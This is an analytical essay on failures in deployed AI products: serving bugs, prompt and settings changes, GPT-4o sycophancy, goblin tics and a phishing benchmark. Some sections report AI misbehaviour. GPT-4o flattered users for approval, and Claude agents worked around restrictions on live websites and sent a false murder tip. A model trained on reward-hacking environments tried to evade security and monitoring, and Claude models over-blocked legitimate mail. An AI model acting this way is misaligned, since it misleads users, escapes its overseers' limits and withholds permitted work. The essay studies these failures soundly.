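On 26 August 2025 Anthropic deployed new sampling code that fixed the rounding problem. The engineers believed they had dealt with the root cause, so they also removed the December workaround, which had been hiding a different bug.

To save time, the software used approximate top-k, which quickly finds a chosen number of the most probable tokens. It may make mistakes among the least probable of these, which hardly matters. But with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together), the compiled operation returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. A model that had given "Paris" a 95% probability as the capital of France might then have to choose from less probable tokens.

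Whether the bug appeared depended on things that should have made no difference, such as which operations ran before it or whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The code also gave correct results on ordinary processors. Claude often recovered from a single wrong word, so its final answer to a test question could still be right. Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to the failed conversations unless users had reported them.

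The company declared the problem solved too early. In a notice of 9 September, quoted by Willison (2025), it said it had fixed a bug affecting Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Three days later it reversed the same change on Opus 3, after noticing user complaints that fitted the bug. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

Anthropic then replaced the shortcut with an exact method. While investigating, its engineers found that the exact method was no longer too slow to use. If they had measured its speed again before August, they might have dropped the shortcut before it did any harm. They could also have compared the shortcut's results with an exact ranking on real TPUs, at many batch sizes, before removing the workaround. That comparison would have caught the bug even if nobody understood it, although thinking to vary the batch size takes experience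 with such chips.

### Skill in running models and skill in training them

Work on the compiler bug drew on rare expertise. Engineers had to trace a rounding error through a sorting operation spread across many chips, then separate it from a fault in a compiler that another company maintains. InfoQ quotes employees of two competitors who recognised the difficulty. Clive Chan of OpenAI wrote that the infrastructure for machine learning "is really hard", and Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind asked whether running Claude on three kinds of hardware was worth the trouble.

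Frontier developers have this skill because they run very large models for millions of people, but it is separate from knowing how training shapes behaviour. An engineer could know exactly which examples and rewards made Claude polite or good at mathematics and still not know that a sorting routine fails at certain batch sizes. Cloud providers also employ specialists in large-scale computing, and Google's engineers, who had written both the shortcut and the compiler, had missed the bug too.

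Still, reinforcement learning involves both skills. A developer usually generates the model's practice answers with serving software, which is fast, then uses separate training software to calculate how the weights should change. Both programs load the same weights, but they round numbers differently and so assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. As a result, the model is trained on answers that, by the training software's calculation, came from a slightly different model.

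*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu et al., 2025) explains how this can make training unstable. To correct for the difference, a developer can weight each answer by its probability under the training software divided by its probability under the serving software. This ratio is the product of the ratios for the answer's tokens. If every token's ratio were off by 0.1% in the same direction, the ratio for a 1,000-token answer would be off by a factor of about 2.7. Real errors partly cancel, but the ratios for long answers can still be extreme, and the correction then adds a lot of noise.

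Their remedy was to switch from bf16, the usual number format, to the older FP16. Bf16 keeps 7 bits for the fractional part of a number and FP16 keeps 10, which makes FP16 eight times more precise. FP16 covers a much narrower range of sizes, but standard software can compensate by scaling the numbers during training. In their experiments, the switch nearly eliminated the mismatch and made training more stable across several algorithms and model families.

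Later work suggests that the format is only part of the problem. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) describes mismatches caused by the two programs rounding at different points in the calculation. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, because a tiny numerical difference can change which few of their many sub-networks process a token.

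A company that cannot run its models accurately may therefore fail to train them well. A bug like the one of August 2025 could do lasting damage during reinforcement learning, because the model would learn from the faulty answers. So frontier developers have reason to count skill in running models as part of their training knowledge. But this skill helps keep a training run stable, and is little help in predicting whether the finished model will flatter its users or follow a harmful instruction. It is also not exclusive to frontier developers. Qi and Liu's team worked at Sea AI Lab and the National University of Singapore, and published the method for anyone to use.

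OpenAI had comparable trouble with Codex, its coding tool. Tibo (2025) recounts in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that a team of engineers spent a week testing possible causes after several weeks of complaints. They found smaller problems rather than a single large fault. A bug in constrained sampling, which restricts the tokens a model may choose so that its output has the right form, could make Codex switch languages mid-sentence. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Some older hardware also gave slightly worse results, so OpenAI stopped using it.

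OpenAI's search still missed a fault in the Codex program itself. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the outside developer johnzfitch, dates the first affected release to 1 October 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings. Johnzfitch reported the cause in January 2026, with benchmarks and instructions for reproducing it.

### The default that most users kept

By April 2026, many regular Claude Code users were complaining that the tool had got worse. Some had cancelled their subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes. It had made the first on purpose and announced it.

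Claude Code has an effort setting, which influences how long the model reasons before it acts. More reasoning generally gives better work but takes more time and uses more of a subscriber's allowance. Opus 4.6 launched in February with high effort as the default, and sometimes it reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium, which in its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks.

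Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny online) defended the medium-effort default when an outside developer published an audit of Claude Code sessions. He called medium effort a "sweet spot" for most users and noted that the program had displayed a message about the change that let them opt out. Anthropic later added reminders and a selector for the setting, but most users stayed on medium. It restored the old default on 7 April, and nine days later it launched Opus 4.7 with a default of xhigh, a level above high.

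Anthropic had predicted the model's behaviour fairly well, since medium effort was faster and a little less capable, as the tests had shown. But it misjudged what users wanted. They told the company they would prefer more intelligence by default and would choose lower effort themselves for simple tasks. An average over most tasks is also a poor guide to performance on the hardest ones, which may be the reason someone pays for the tool. Anthropic could have learned this from interviews or a trial with some customers, neither of which requires any knowledge of training. It now plans gradual rollouts for any change that might trade away intelligence, with a "soak period" to watch the effects before going further.

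In this episode, Anthropic knowingly accepted a small loss of quality in exchange for speed, although it said in its April postmortem that it never intentionally degrades its models. That assurance holds only if "models" means the weights and not the settings customers use them with. An Anthropic account made that distinction explicitly in a post quoted in Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?*, blaming the software around the models and saying that the models "didn't regress".

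Two months later Anthropic did secretly restrict a model, Claude Fable 5. For the first two days after the model's launch in June 2026, the company applied hidden measures to requests about developing advanced language models, according to the Russian-language article *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026). The possible methods included altering prompts and adjusting the model's internal signals as it ran. Anthropic estimated that the measures affected about 0.03% of traffic. It dropped them on 10 June, and in November a company representative, Edwin Arbus, called them a mistake. Users who got a poor answer in those two days couldn't tell whether a hidden restriction or a bug had caused it, though the measures don't show that the earlier faults were deliberate.

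### Reasoning erased on every turn

Anthropic intended the 26 March change to save time and money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for its file edits and commands remain available to it. It also keeps recently processed text in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper. After a long pause, the text drops out of the cache and the system has to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic intended Claude Code to delete the old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, then continue as normal.

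Because of a bug, the system kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning. After one long pause in a session, every later request included an instruction to keep only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of a task, even the reasoning behind that task was deleted. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it repeat itself and pick odd tools. The repeated deletions also caused cache misses, which Anthropic believes is why some people used up their allowances unusually fast.

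The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and trials by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions. After the investigation began, engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause.

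Anthropic described sessions left idle for over an hour as a corner case. Willison (2026), commenting on the postmortem, had 11 such sessions open as he wrote and estimated that he prompted more in old sessions than in new ones. He is an unusually heavy user, but the complaints came from heavy users. A tester who knew their habits would have left a session idle for over an hour, then sent several messages, checking each time what remained in the model's context.

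Software engineers could have prevented this fault without knowing how Anthropic trained Claude. Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. This was a single test on a known bug, so it is weak evidence of how many others the reviewer would catch. It does suggest that finding the bug required information in the code, not an engineer's intuition. Anthropic is now giving its reviewer access to more code and has promised that more of its staff will use the same version of Claude Code as customers. OpenAI had moved its employees to the customers' version of Codex the previous October.

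### The word limit

On 16 April, the day Opus 4.7 came out, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt instructing the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls, such as running a command or opening a file, and at most 100 words in a final response unless the task needed more detail. The company wanted to make the new model less wordy, which it had also tried to do through training and changes to how the product displays reasoning. Anthropic had tested the line internally for several weeks, and the evaluations had shown no harm.

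After the complaints, engineers ran ablations with a broader set of evaluations. On one evaluation, the line lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Anthropic deleted the line on 20 April.

A drop of that size is easy to miss. If a model solves 70% of the tasks in a 500-task evaluation, two independent runs would typically differ by about 2.9 percentage points by chance, so a three-point drop would be weak evidence of a real decline. Each version would have to be tested on nearly 1,900 tasks for that drop to be twice the typical chance difference, although comparing the versions task by task can reduce that number. Anthropic did not publish the size of its evaluation or say whether the 3% drop was in percentage points.

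The staff tests may also have differed from what customers received. Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code on 31 March, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Medina's *Claude Code Leaked Source Code Analysis* found that the company's internal version already contained the same word limits, which were credited with a small saving of about 1.2% in the model's output. According to the April postmortem, the line caused the problem "in combination with other prompt changes", and staff may have tested it without some of those changes.

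Anthropic knew a good deal that suggested its prompt could cause trouble. It wrote in the postmortem that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems. Its launch announcement warned that the model "takes the instructions literally" and advised users to adjust prompts written for earlier models. *Working with Claude Opus 4.7*, a guide for users, warned that the model might now follow an instruction such as "be brief" more precisely. This advice to customers applied directly to Anthropic's own prompt.

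Opus 4.6 lost the same 3%, even though it was supposed to follow instructions more loosely than the new model, so the drop probably wasn't just a result of the new model obeying the limit too strictly. The text between tool calls may have helped both models keep track of their work, in which case shortening it would hurt either one. Anthropic did not publish an explanation of the drop.

Anthropic's descriptions of Opus 4.7's wordiness also conflict. *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026), published on launch day, describes the model as less wordy by default than Opus 4.6. A week later, the postmortem described it as quite wordy compared with Opus 4.6. Both can be true if the model wrote shorter answers but reasoned at greater length, and the launch announcement does mention longer reasoning. If so, the word limit applied to the model's answers, which were already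 shorter.

Of the six faults, this one comes closest to testing the kind of knowledge that frontier developers claim. To foresee it, Anthropic would have had to predict how much a particular instruction would hurt a particular model's coding, given everything else in the prompt. The people who trained Opus 4.7 were better placed than anyone to make that prediction. Anthropic had the right general idea about wordiness and intelligence, but it needed a broader evaluation to find out how much harm the limit did. The company now runs a wide set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and restricts changes meant for one model to that model.

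## Failures that began in training and were patched in the settings

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update changed the model's weights and made it sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model single-mindedly pursues people's approval, often by flattering them or agreeing with them instead of giving better answers. The new GPT-4o overpraised its users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the rollout on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later.

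OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short first explanation, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company trained and tested the update and why it went ahead with the release.

### How approval outweighed the main reward

OpenAI updates GPT-4o by testing many small post-training changes separately, then combining them in a single model and evaluating the result. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains from a person's earlier conversations) and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

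These clicks are useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people tend to like agreement, and they often click before they find out whether the advice was any good. Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI, which had collected the clicks for a couple of years, seemed to be training on them for the first time. OpenAI's short post had described them as a normal part of how it teaches its models, so perhaps only the form or strength of the signal was new.

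OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a user asks whether to quit a steady job to sell candles. The primary signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.4 and 0.8. If the thumbs signal makes up a share *w* of the total reward, the frank answer scores 0.8 − 0.4*w* overall and the flattering one 0.5 + 0.3*w*. When *w* is above about 0.43, the flattering answer scores higher, and reinforcement learning pushes the model towards flattery.

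Suppose that two separate changes each shift a quarter of the total weight from the primary signal towards approval. With either change alone, the frank answer still scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.575, but with both it scores lower, at 0.60 to 0.65. An engineer who tested the changes one at a time would have approved each one. This fits OpenAI's account, in which every change had looked beneficial individually but the combination may have been enough to make the model sycophantic.

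xAI faced a similar problem with combinations when it investigated Grok's three prompt lines, but it could test a combination by generating some more replies. Testing a combination of training changes means training another model. Ten candidate changes have 1,024 combinations, so a developer has to choose a few and rely on judgement for the rest. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and published no results from training runs with one change left out. The account is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much of the flattery came from the thumbs signal.

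### The tests and the testers

Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the new GPT-4o, which run the model on fixed sets of questions, looked fine, including most of those that measured behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The people who tried it seemed to like it.

The A/B test was a weak check for sycophancy. Among other things, it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which the new reward signal had just trained the model to improve. A model that had learned to flatter people for approval would do well on that measure. The safety evaluations that could block a release were mostly about malicious users, and none of the release evaluations tracked sycophancy.

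OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the company had not turned that principle into a test that new models had to pass.

OpenAI also had experienced model designers talk to each new model before release, in sessions it called "vibe checks". It wrote that these people had absorbed the Model Spec but also used judgement and taste, "trusting how the model feels in real use". Some of them said that the April model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh a few people's impressions against the update's good scores. It released the update, and later called that "the wrong call". It wrote that the testers had been picking up on a blind spot in its other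 measures.

This is documented evidence that unwritten judgement existed inside a frontier developer, and that the developer gave it too little weight in its release process. The testers had noticed something that the evaluations did not detect. They were also model designers, although it is unclear how much of their skill came from training models and how much from long hours of talking to them.

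Accounts differ on how clearly the testers stated their concern. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the A/B tests favoured a candidate labelled "HH" internally because users came back more often. According to the article, the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management approved it to prioritise engagement.

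Both accounts might be true if the team gave its warning outside the formal testing. If The Decoder is right, the testers could name the fault, and management overruled a plain warning. If OpenAI is right, the testers had only a sense that something was wrong, which is closer to tacit knowledge in the strict sense and much easier for a manager to dismiss.

Such a warning is also hard to act on. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes in his newsletter, Interconnects, that odd models are common in development and that testers can talk themselves into thinking a model is good or bad. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release. Suppose, for illustration, that one update in ten has a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has about a 23% chance of being seriously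 faulty, which is more than double the 10% rate for all updates but still means the update is probably sound.

A 23% chance might well justify a week's delay for a product with 500 million weekly users. To judge that properly, OpenAI would need to know how often its testers' unease had proved right in the past, and it published no such record. It did promise to block future releases based on human impressions if necessary, even when A/B tests look good, and said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. These evaluations would let anyone measure part of what the testers sensed, but they won't help when testers next feel uneasy about a fault that nobody has named.

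### A prompt patch on Sunday, old weights on Monday

OpenAI monitored the new model over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed ChatGPT's system prompt, hoping to reduce much of the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

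Aidan McLaughlin gave the first public explanation from inside OpenAI, writing that the update had launched "with a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and that the company had found an antidote. Willison (2025) then compared the old and new prompts, which a well-known jailbreaker had extracted from the chatbot. The old prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences during a conversation, similar to the instruction that xAI later blamed for Grok's replies to hateful posts.

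On this evidence, the episode looked like a configuration failure, and Willison blamed the old prompt for the sycophancy. In a longer account three days later, OpenAI blamed training and mentioned the system prompt only as part of the repair. Willison then called the prompt change a temporary fix.

Both explanations may be partly right. To separate them, OpenAI would have to test the old and new weights, each with the old and new prompts. If the new weights flattered users under both prompts and the old weights under neither, the cause would lie in training. If only the new weights with the old prompt did so, the failure would have required both the training change and the old prompt. OpenAI published no such comparison. It withdrew the new weights after changing the prompt, which suggests that the prompt change alone had not solved the problem, or at least that the company wasn't confident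 it would.

According to The Decoder, the March version that OpenAI restored also had sycophancy problems, so the April update may have strengthened an existing tendency.

### The goblin habit

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the overuse of "goblin" and "gremlin" through several models. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked for verbal tics in its answers. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include both words in the search. Since the launch, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming.

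The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time the company found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the system prompt for one of them, Nerdy, told the model to be a playful and "unapologetically nerdy" mentor. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so on average they had about 78 times as many mentions of the word as other answers.

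That made the system prompt an obvious possible cause, and OpenAI says it did explain some of the quirkiness. But the passages OpenAI published contain instructions to use playful language and no mention of creatures, and goblins had been appearing more often with each new model. The researchers suspected that something in training was strengthening the habit.

OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach its models these personalities, with a reward signal that favoured nerdy answers. With help from Codex, the researchers compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The task had to be the same because an answer about folklore, for example, has a good reason to mention goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the answers that contained either word.

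If creatures had made no difference to the reward, that figure should have been close to half. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it checked, but the smallest number that can produce 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring creatures. A fair coin would land heads at least 16 times in 21 tosses only about 1.3% of the time, so the preference was probably real. The percentage shows how widespread the preference was across datasets, not how much creatures raised the score. OpenAI also doesn't explain why its scoring favoured them.

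The reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, yet the habit also appeared in answers written without that prompt. OpenAI tracked both kinds of answer during training and found that creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in each, though from a lower starting point without the prompt. Reinforcement learning had changed weights that the model uses in every conversation.

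OpenAI thinks a feedback loop then strengthened the habit. The Nerdy prompt called for playful answers, and the reward signal scored them highly. Some of those answers happened to mention goblins, and the model began to mention goblins more often in its practice answers. OpenAI reused some of the model's answers as examples in later training, so the model learned the habit again from its own writing, this time without the reward. When researchers searched the examples used to train GPT-5.5, they found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. They also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but judged most mentions of frogs to be legitimate.

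OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then used creature words less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured those words and filtered them out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. This increase without the suspect prompt is the best evidence in the case that the fault was in the weights.

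When OpenAI's employees tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, they noticed the goblins immediately. To suppress them, the company added a line to Codex's developer prompt, which works much like a system prompt. It also published a command that starts Codex without the goblin instructions, so customers can run the ablation themselves. If the creatures return, the customer learns that the instructions were suppressing them, but not why the model needed such instructions.

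OpenAI could measure training's contribution because it watched the habit grow during training while the prompt stayed the same. xAI could not do this with its ablations on Grok.

### Trained persistence and live websites

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including sites run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that most of the cases involved what the company calls "persistence". When Claude could not complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

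According to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*, Anthropic linked this to faults in its training environments, the practice tasks a model attempts during reinforcement learning. In a faulty environment, a model can earn a high score by exploiting a loophole or ignoring a restriction, which researchers call reward hacking. A model that often succeeds this way in training may keep looking for loopholes afterwards.

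An experiment that Anthropic had described in August lends some support to this explanation. In April, the company reviewed its training environments and found that more than 10% of those in use had problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks or wrong settings, according to the Japanese technology outlet ITmedia (2026). It then deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which reward hacking had occurred or was possible. In simulations, this model tried to get around security barriers and safety monitoring to complete its tasks. It had shown no comparable behavior before that training.

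This comparison is good evidence that such environments can produce the behaviour, but weaker evidence about the models Anthropic released, which were trained on a much broader mixture of tasks and did not behave as dangerously in the simulations. Anthropic also said that reward hacking was not the only cause of such problems.

The other cause was live internet access. Without it, Claude could have worked around restrictions only inside a test, where no outside organisation would have noticed. How much trained behaviour and loose settings each contributed varied from case to case. In July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police and invited tips about an unsolved murder, and Claude wrote and sent a false one.

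According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the instructions ruled out actions such as logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic interpreted the transcript as showing that the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. Claude had not encountered an obstacle, so "persistence" describes this case poorly. A clearer instruction might have prevented the submission, and on an offline copy of the page the tip would have reached nobody.

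Instructions did not always work, though. In another evaluation, Anthropic told Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form, but several times the model submitted it anyway, apparently because it expected another confirmation page and so misjudged which click was the last one.

Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, having previously restricted it for only some. According to AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the suspension will last until the company has confirmed that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* adds that Anthropic dropped some public evaluations, moved others offline and tightened the tools its models use to reach the web. These measures protect other people's websites without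 changing Claude's weights, but Anthropic is also modifying its training to make the behaviour less likely.

### Cause and repair

Developers usually patch the settings first, whatever caused the failure. Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's opinions belong with the cases above because xAI patched the prompt while promising to change the model.

| Failure | What training contributed | Quick repair | Slower repair |
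|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery, 2025 | Reward signals that together favoured agreement | New system prompt | Return to the previous weights |
| Grok 4's searches for Musk's views, 2025 | Probably a habit of reasoning about its maker's opinions | New system prompt | Promised change to the model |
| GPT-5.5's goblins, 2026 | A reward for creature metaphors, then reused answers | New line in Codex's prompt | Changed rewards and filtered data for later training |
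| Claude's actions on live websites, 2026 | Probably a habit of working around restrictions | No live internet access in internal evaluations | Changes to training |

Classifying these failures by their quick repair would make all four configuration failures. That would understate how surprised the people who trained the models were, and it would make the defence that developers' embarrassments mostly come from the settings look stronger than it is. In the GPT-4o case, an OpenAI employee gave the explanation that fitted the patch, and the company replaced it within days. If OpenAI had stopped investigating once the prompt seemed to work, it might not have corrected that explanation.

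The opposite mistake is also possible. A developer could respond to a bad system prompt by training its next model to resist such instructions, which would repair in the weights a fault that began in the prompt. In its first post on sycophancy, OpenAI promised to refine both its training techniques and its system prompts. Both were reasonable precautions whichever had caused the flattery, so the promise is weak evidence about the cause.

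Changing either the settings or the weights while keeping the other fixed gives better evidence of what caused a failure. For instance, the comparison with other companies' cloud services helped rule out Claude's weights as the cause of the stray Thai and Chinese characters. GPT-5.5 kept mentioning goblins without the Nerdy prompt, so its weights were probably the cause.

Some failures have no single cause. Cutting the internet connection would have prevented the break-ins by Claude models during security tests, and better training might have prevented them too. If one of these fixes works, that doesn't rule out the other cause.

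A patch in the settings also protects only the products that include it. The goblin line is in Codex's instructions, so a software company that builds on GPT-5.5 with its own prompt has to deal with the goblin problem itself. Anthropic's suspension likewise covers only its internal evaluations, and customers can still connect Claude to live websites. Those customers depend on whatever restrictions surround the model and on its training. According to UA.News, Anthropic says that training is still insufficient for search and computer use.

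## Why the same instruction affects different models differently

A system prompt that suits one model can make another perform worse. In *Some 2025 LLM System Prompts*, Gwern describes a blogger who complained that Claude 4 models could not do even simple copyediting. The cause turned out to be an old system prompt for ChatGPT.

xAI's account of Grok's antisemitic replies in July 2025 points the other way. NewsNation's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* also quotes the company's phrase, "independent of the underlying language model". Read broadly, it predicts that the retired prompt lines would have had much the same effect on any comparable model, which an experiment could test.

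### Main effects and interactions

A factor's main effect is the average change it produces across all settings of the other factors. An interaction is the extent to which one factor's effect depends on the setting of another. If the retired lines had only a main effect, they would raise the rate of hateful replies by about the same amount on every model. If they interacted strongly with the model, the size of the increase would depend on which model received them.

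*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) gives figures that show the arithmetic. In this experiment, models acting as email assistants decided whether to follow or block the link in each message. Some messages were phishing, fraudulent emails that try to get the reader to open a harmful link. Litvak varied the system prompt, which was either neutral or focused on security, and separately varied the wording of the request that came with each email. For Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, recall (the share of phishing emails blocked) was as follows.

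| System prompt | Neutral user prompt | Security-focused user prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 52.8% | 67.4% |
| Security-focused | 98.5% | 85.7% |

Recall averages 92.1% across the two user prompts with the security-focused system prompt and 60.1% with the neutral one, so the system prompt's main effect is +32.0 percentage points. The user prompt's main effect, calculated the same way down the columns, is only +0.9 points.

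That small average is misleading because it combines two opposite effects that nearly cancel. The security-focused user prompt raised recall by 14.6 points under the neutral system prompt and lowered it by 12.8 points under the security-focused system prompt. The interaction is the second change minus the first, or −27.4 points.

Part of the interaction arises because recall cannot exceed 100%. If the two improvements had added up, recall with both security prompts would have been 113.1%, so at least 13.1 points of the shortfall were unavoidable. That limit does not explain the other 14.3 points. Adding the second security prompt made the assistant worse at catching phishing than it had been with one.

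This is an interaction between two pieces of text, with the model held fixed. Testing xAI's phrase requires making the model the second factor. Litvak ran the same four conditions on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the system prompt's main effect was +37.4 points, only 5.4 more than on Gemini 3 Flash. These two models from the same company responded to the prompt in much the same way, while models from different companies often responded differently from one another.

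### One instruction on eleven models

Litvak's full benchmark tested 11 models on 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing, under each of 10 prompt strategies, for a total of 220,000 decisions. One strategy told the assistant to check whether the sender's address and the link belonged to the same web domain. A later version kept that rule but also let the assistant block emails that looked suspicious in other ways. With this added permission, ten of the eleven models caught more of the phishing that the plain rule had missed. False alarms, meaning legitimate emails that were blocked, also increased, but by very different amounts across models.

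| Model | False alarms under the plain rule | False alarms with the added permission |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% | 8.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.1% | 15.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6% | 51.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.6% | 67.6% |

The permission raised the false-alarm rate by 4.4 points on GPT-4o-mini and by 65.0 points on Claude Haiku 4.5, a difference of 60.6 points. The average increase of 34.7 points is far from the result for either model. An engineer who had tested the new wording only on GPT-4o-mini could reasonably have approved it, but on Haiku it would have blocked two thirds of a customer's legitimate mail.

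The plain rule appeared to help GPT-4o-mini and harm Haiku. GPT-4o-mini's recall rose from an average of 32.8% under six more general prompts to 93.7%, while Haiku's fell from 94.6% to 75.4%. Much of the recall Haiku lost had probably come from indiscriminate blocking, since it had also blocked 81.2% of the legitimate emails under the general prompts. Litvak instead takes the drop as a sign that a narrow instruction can displace better reasoning.

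Some models treated the permission as a limited exception, while others, including both Claude models, became suspicious of almost everything. Litvak attributes the differences to "pre-deployment disposition", the habits a model learns in training, before it receives any prompt. That term describes the pattern more than it explains it. The eleven models differ in size, data and post-training, so the experiment can't show which difference was responsible.

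The benchmark also supports the narrower reading of xAI's statement. With its weights unchanged, GPT-4o-mini let through less than 1% of phishing emails under one general prompt and 97% under another, so a few sentences can greatly change a model's behaviour. Sorting synthetic email is very different from replying to users on X, but the results make it unsafe to assume that an instruction will affect different models in the same way.

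### What a system prompt changes inside a model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which turns the numbers from the layer below into new ones. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, measured how much a system prompt changes those numbers. They asked 17 openly available models, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, the same 100 questions with no system prompt and again with each of 20 system prompts. At every layer, they compared the numbers with and without a system prompt using centered kernel alignment, a similarity score that is 1 when the relations among the tokens are unchanged. They counted a layer as changed if the score fell below 0.95. The score averages about 0.997 when the prompts are identical.

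The effect depended heavily on the kind of instruction. In the 14 smaller models, prompts that assigned a persona, such as a grumpy old man who hates technology, changed 50.3% of the layers on average. Format instructions, such as a demand for bullet points, changed 44.5%, and claims of expertise in a subject changed 26.2%. Safety instructions changed only 7.3%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 4.9% for near-empty prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant."

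The share of changed layers varied just as much between models. Averaged over all the prompts, it ranged from 3.6% in the smallest Qwen model to 68.8% in OLMo-2-7B. Size alone doesn't explain this, since persona prompts changed 81.5% of the layers in the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 but 33.0% in the 72-billion-weight Qwen 2.5.

To check that the changed layers affected the output, Usama and Chang ran each model with a system prompt and replaced the numbers in its five most altered layers with those from a run without the prompt. They then did the same with the five least altered layers. On ten programming questions, replacing the numbers in the most altered layers had a larger effect on how much of the answer looked like code in 16 of the 17 models.

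They also report a rank correlation of 0.761 between internal change and behaviour across the 17 models. Models in which prompts changed more layers also tended to vary their answers more from one prompt to the next. The researchers measured this variation by how little the answers overlapped in wording, which captures style much better than values. A polite refusal and a rude one can share hardly any words, and two nearly identical sentences can take opposite sides. Without format prompts, which change wording almost by definition, the correlation was 0.645.

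The low figure for safety instructions also calls for some caution, because the questions covered facts, reasoning, creative writing and following instructions, and a rule against helping with violence probably applied to few of them. A small internal change can also have a large effect on behavior. Usama and Chang cite earlier research in which a single direction in a model's internal numbers controlled whether it refused a request, and a shift along one direction need not change many layers.

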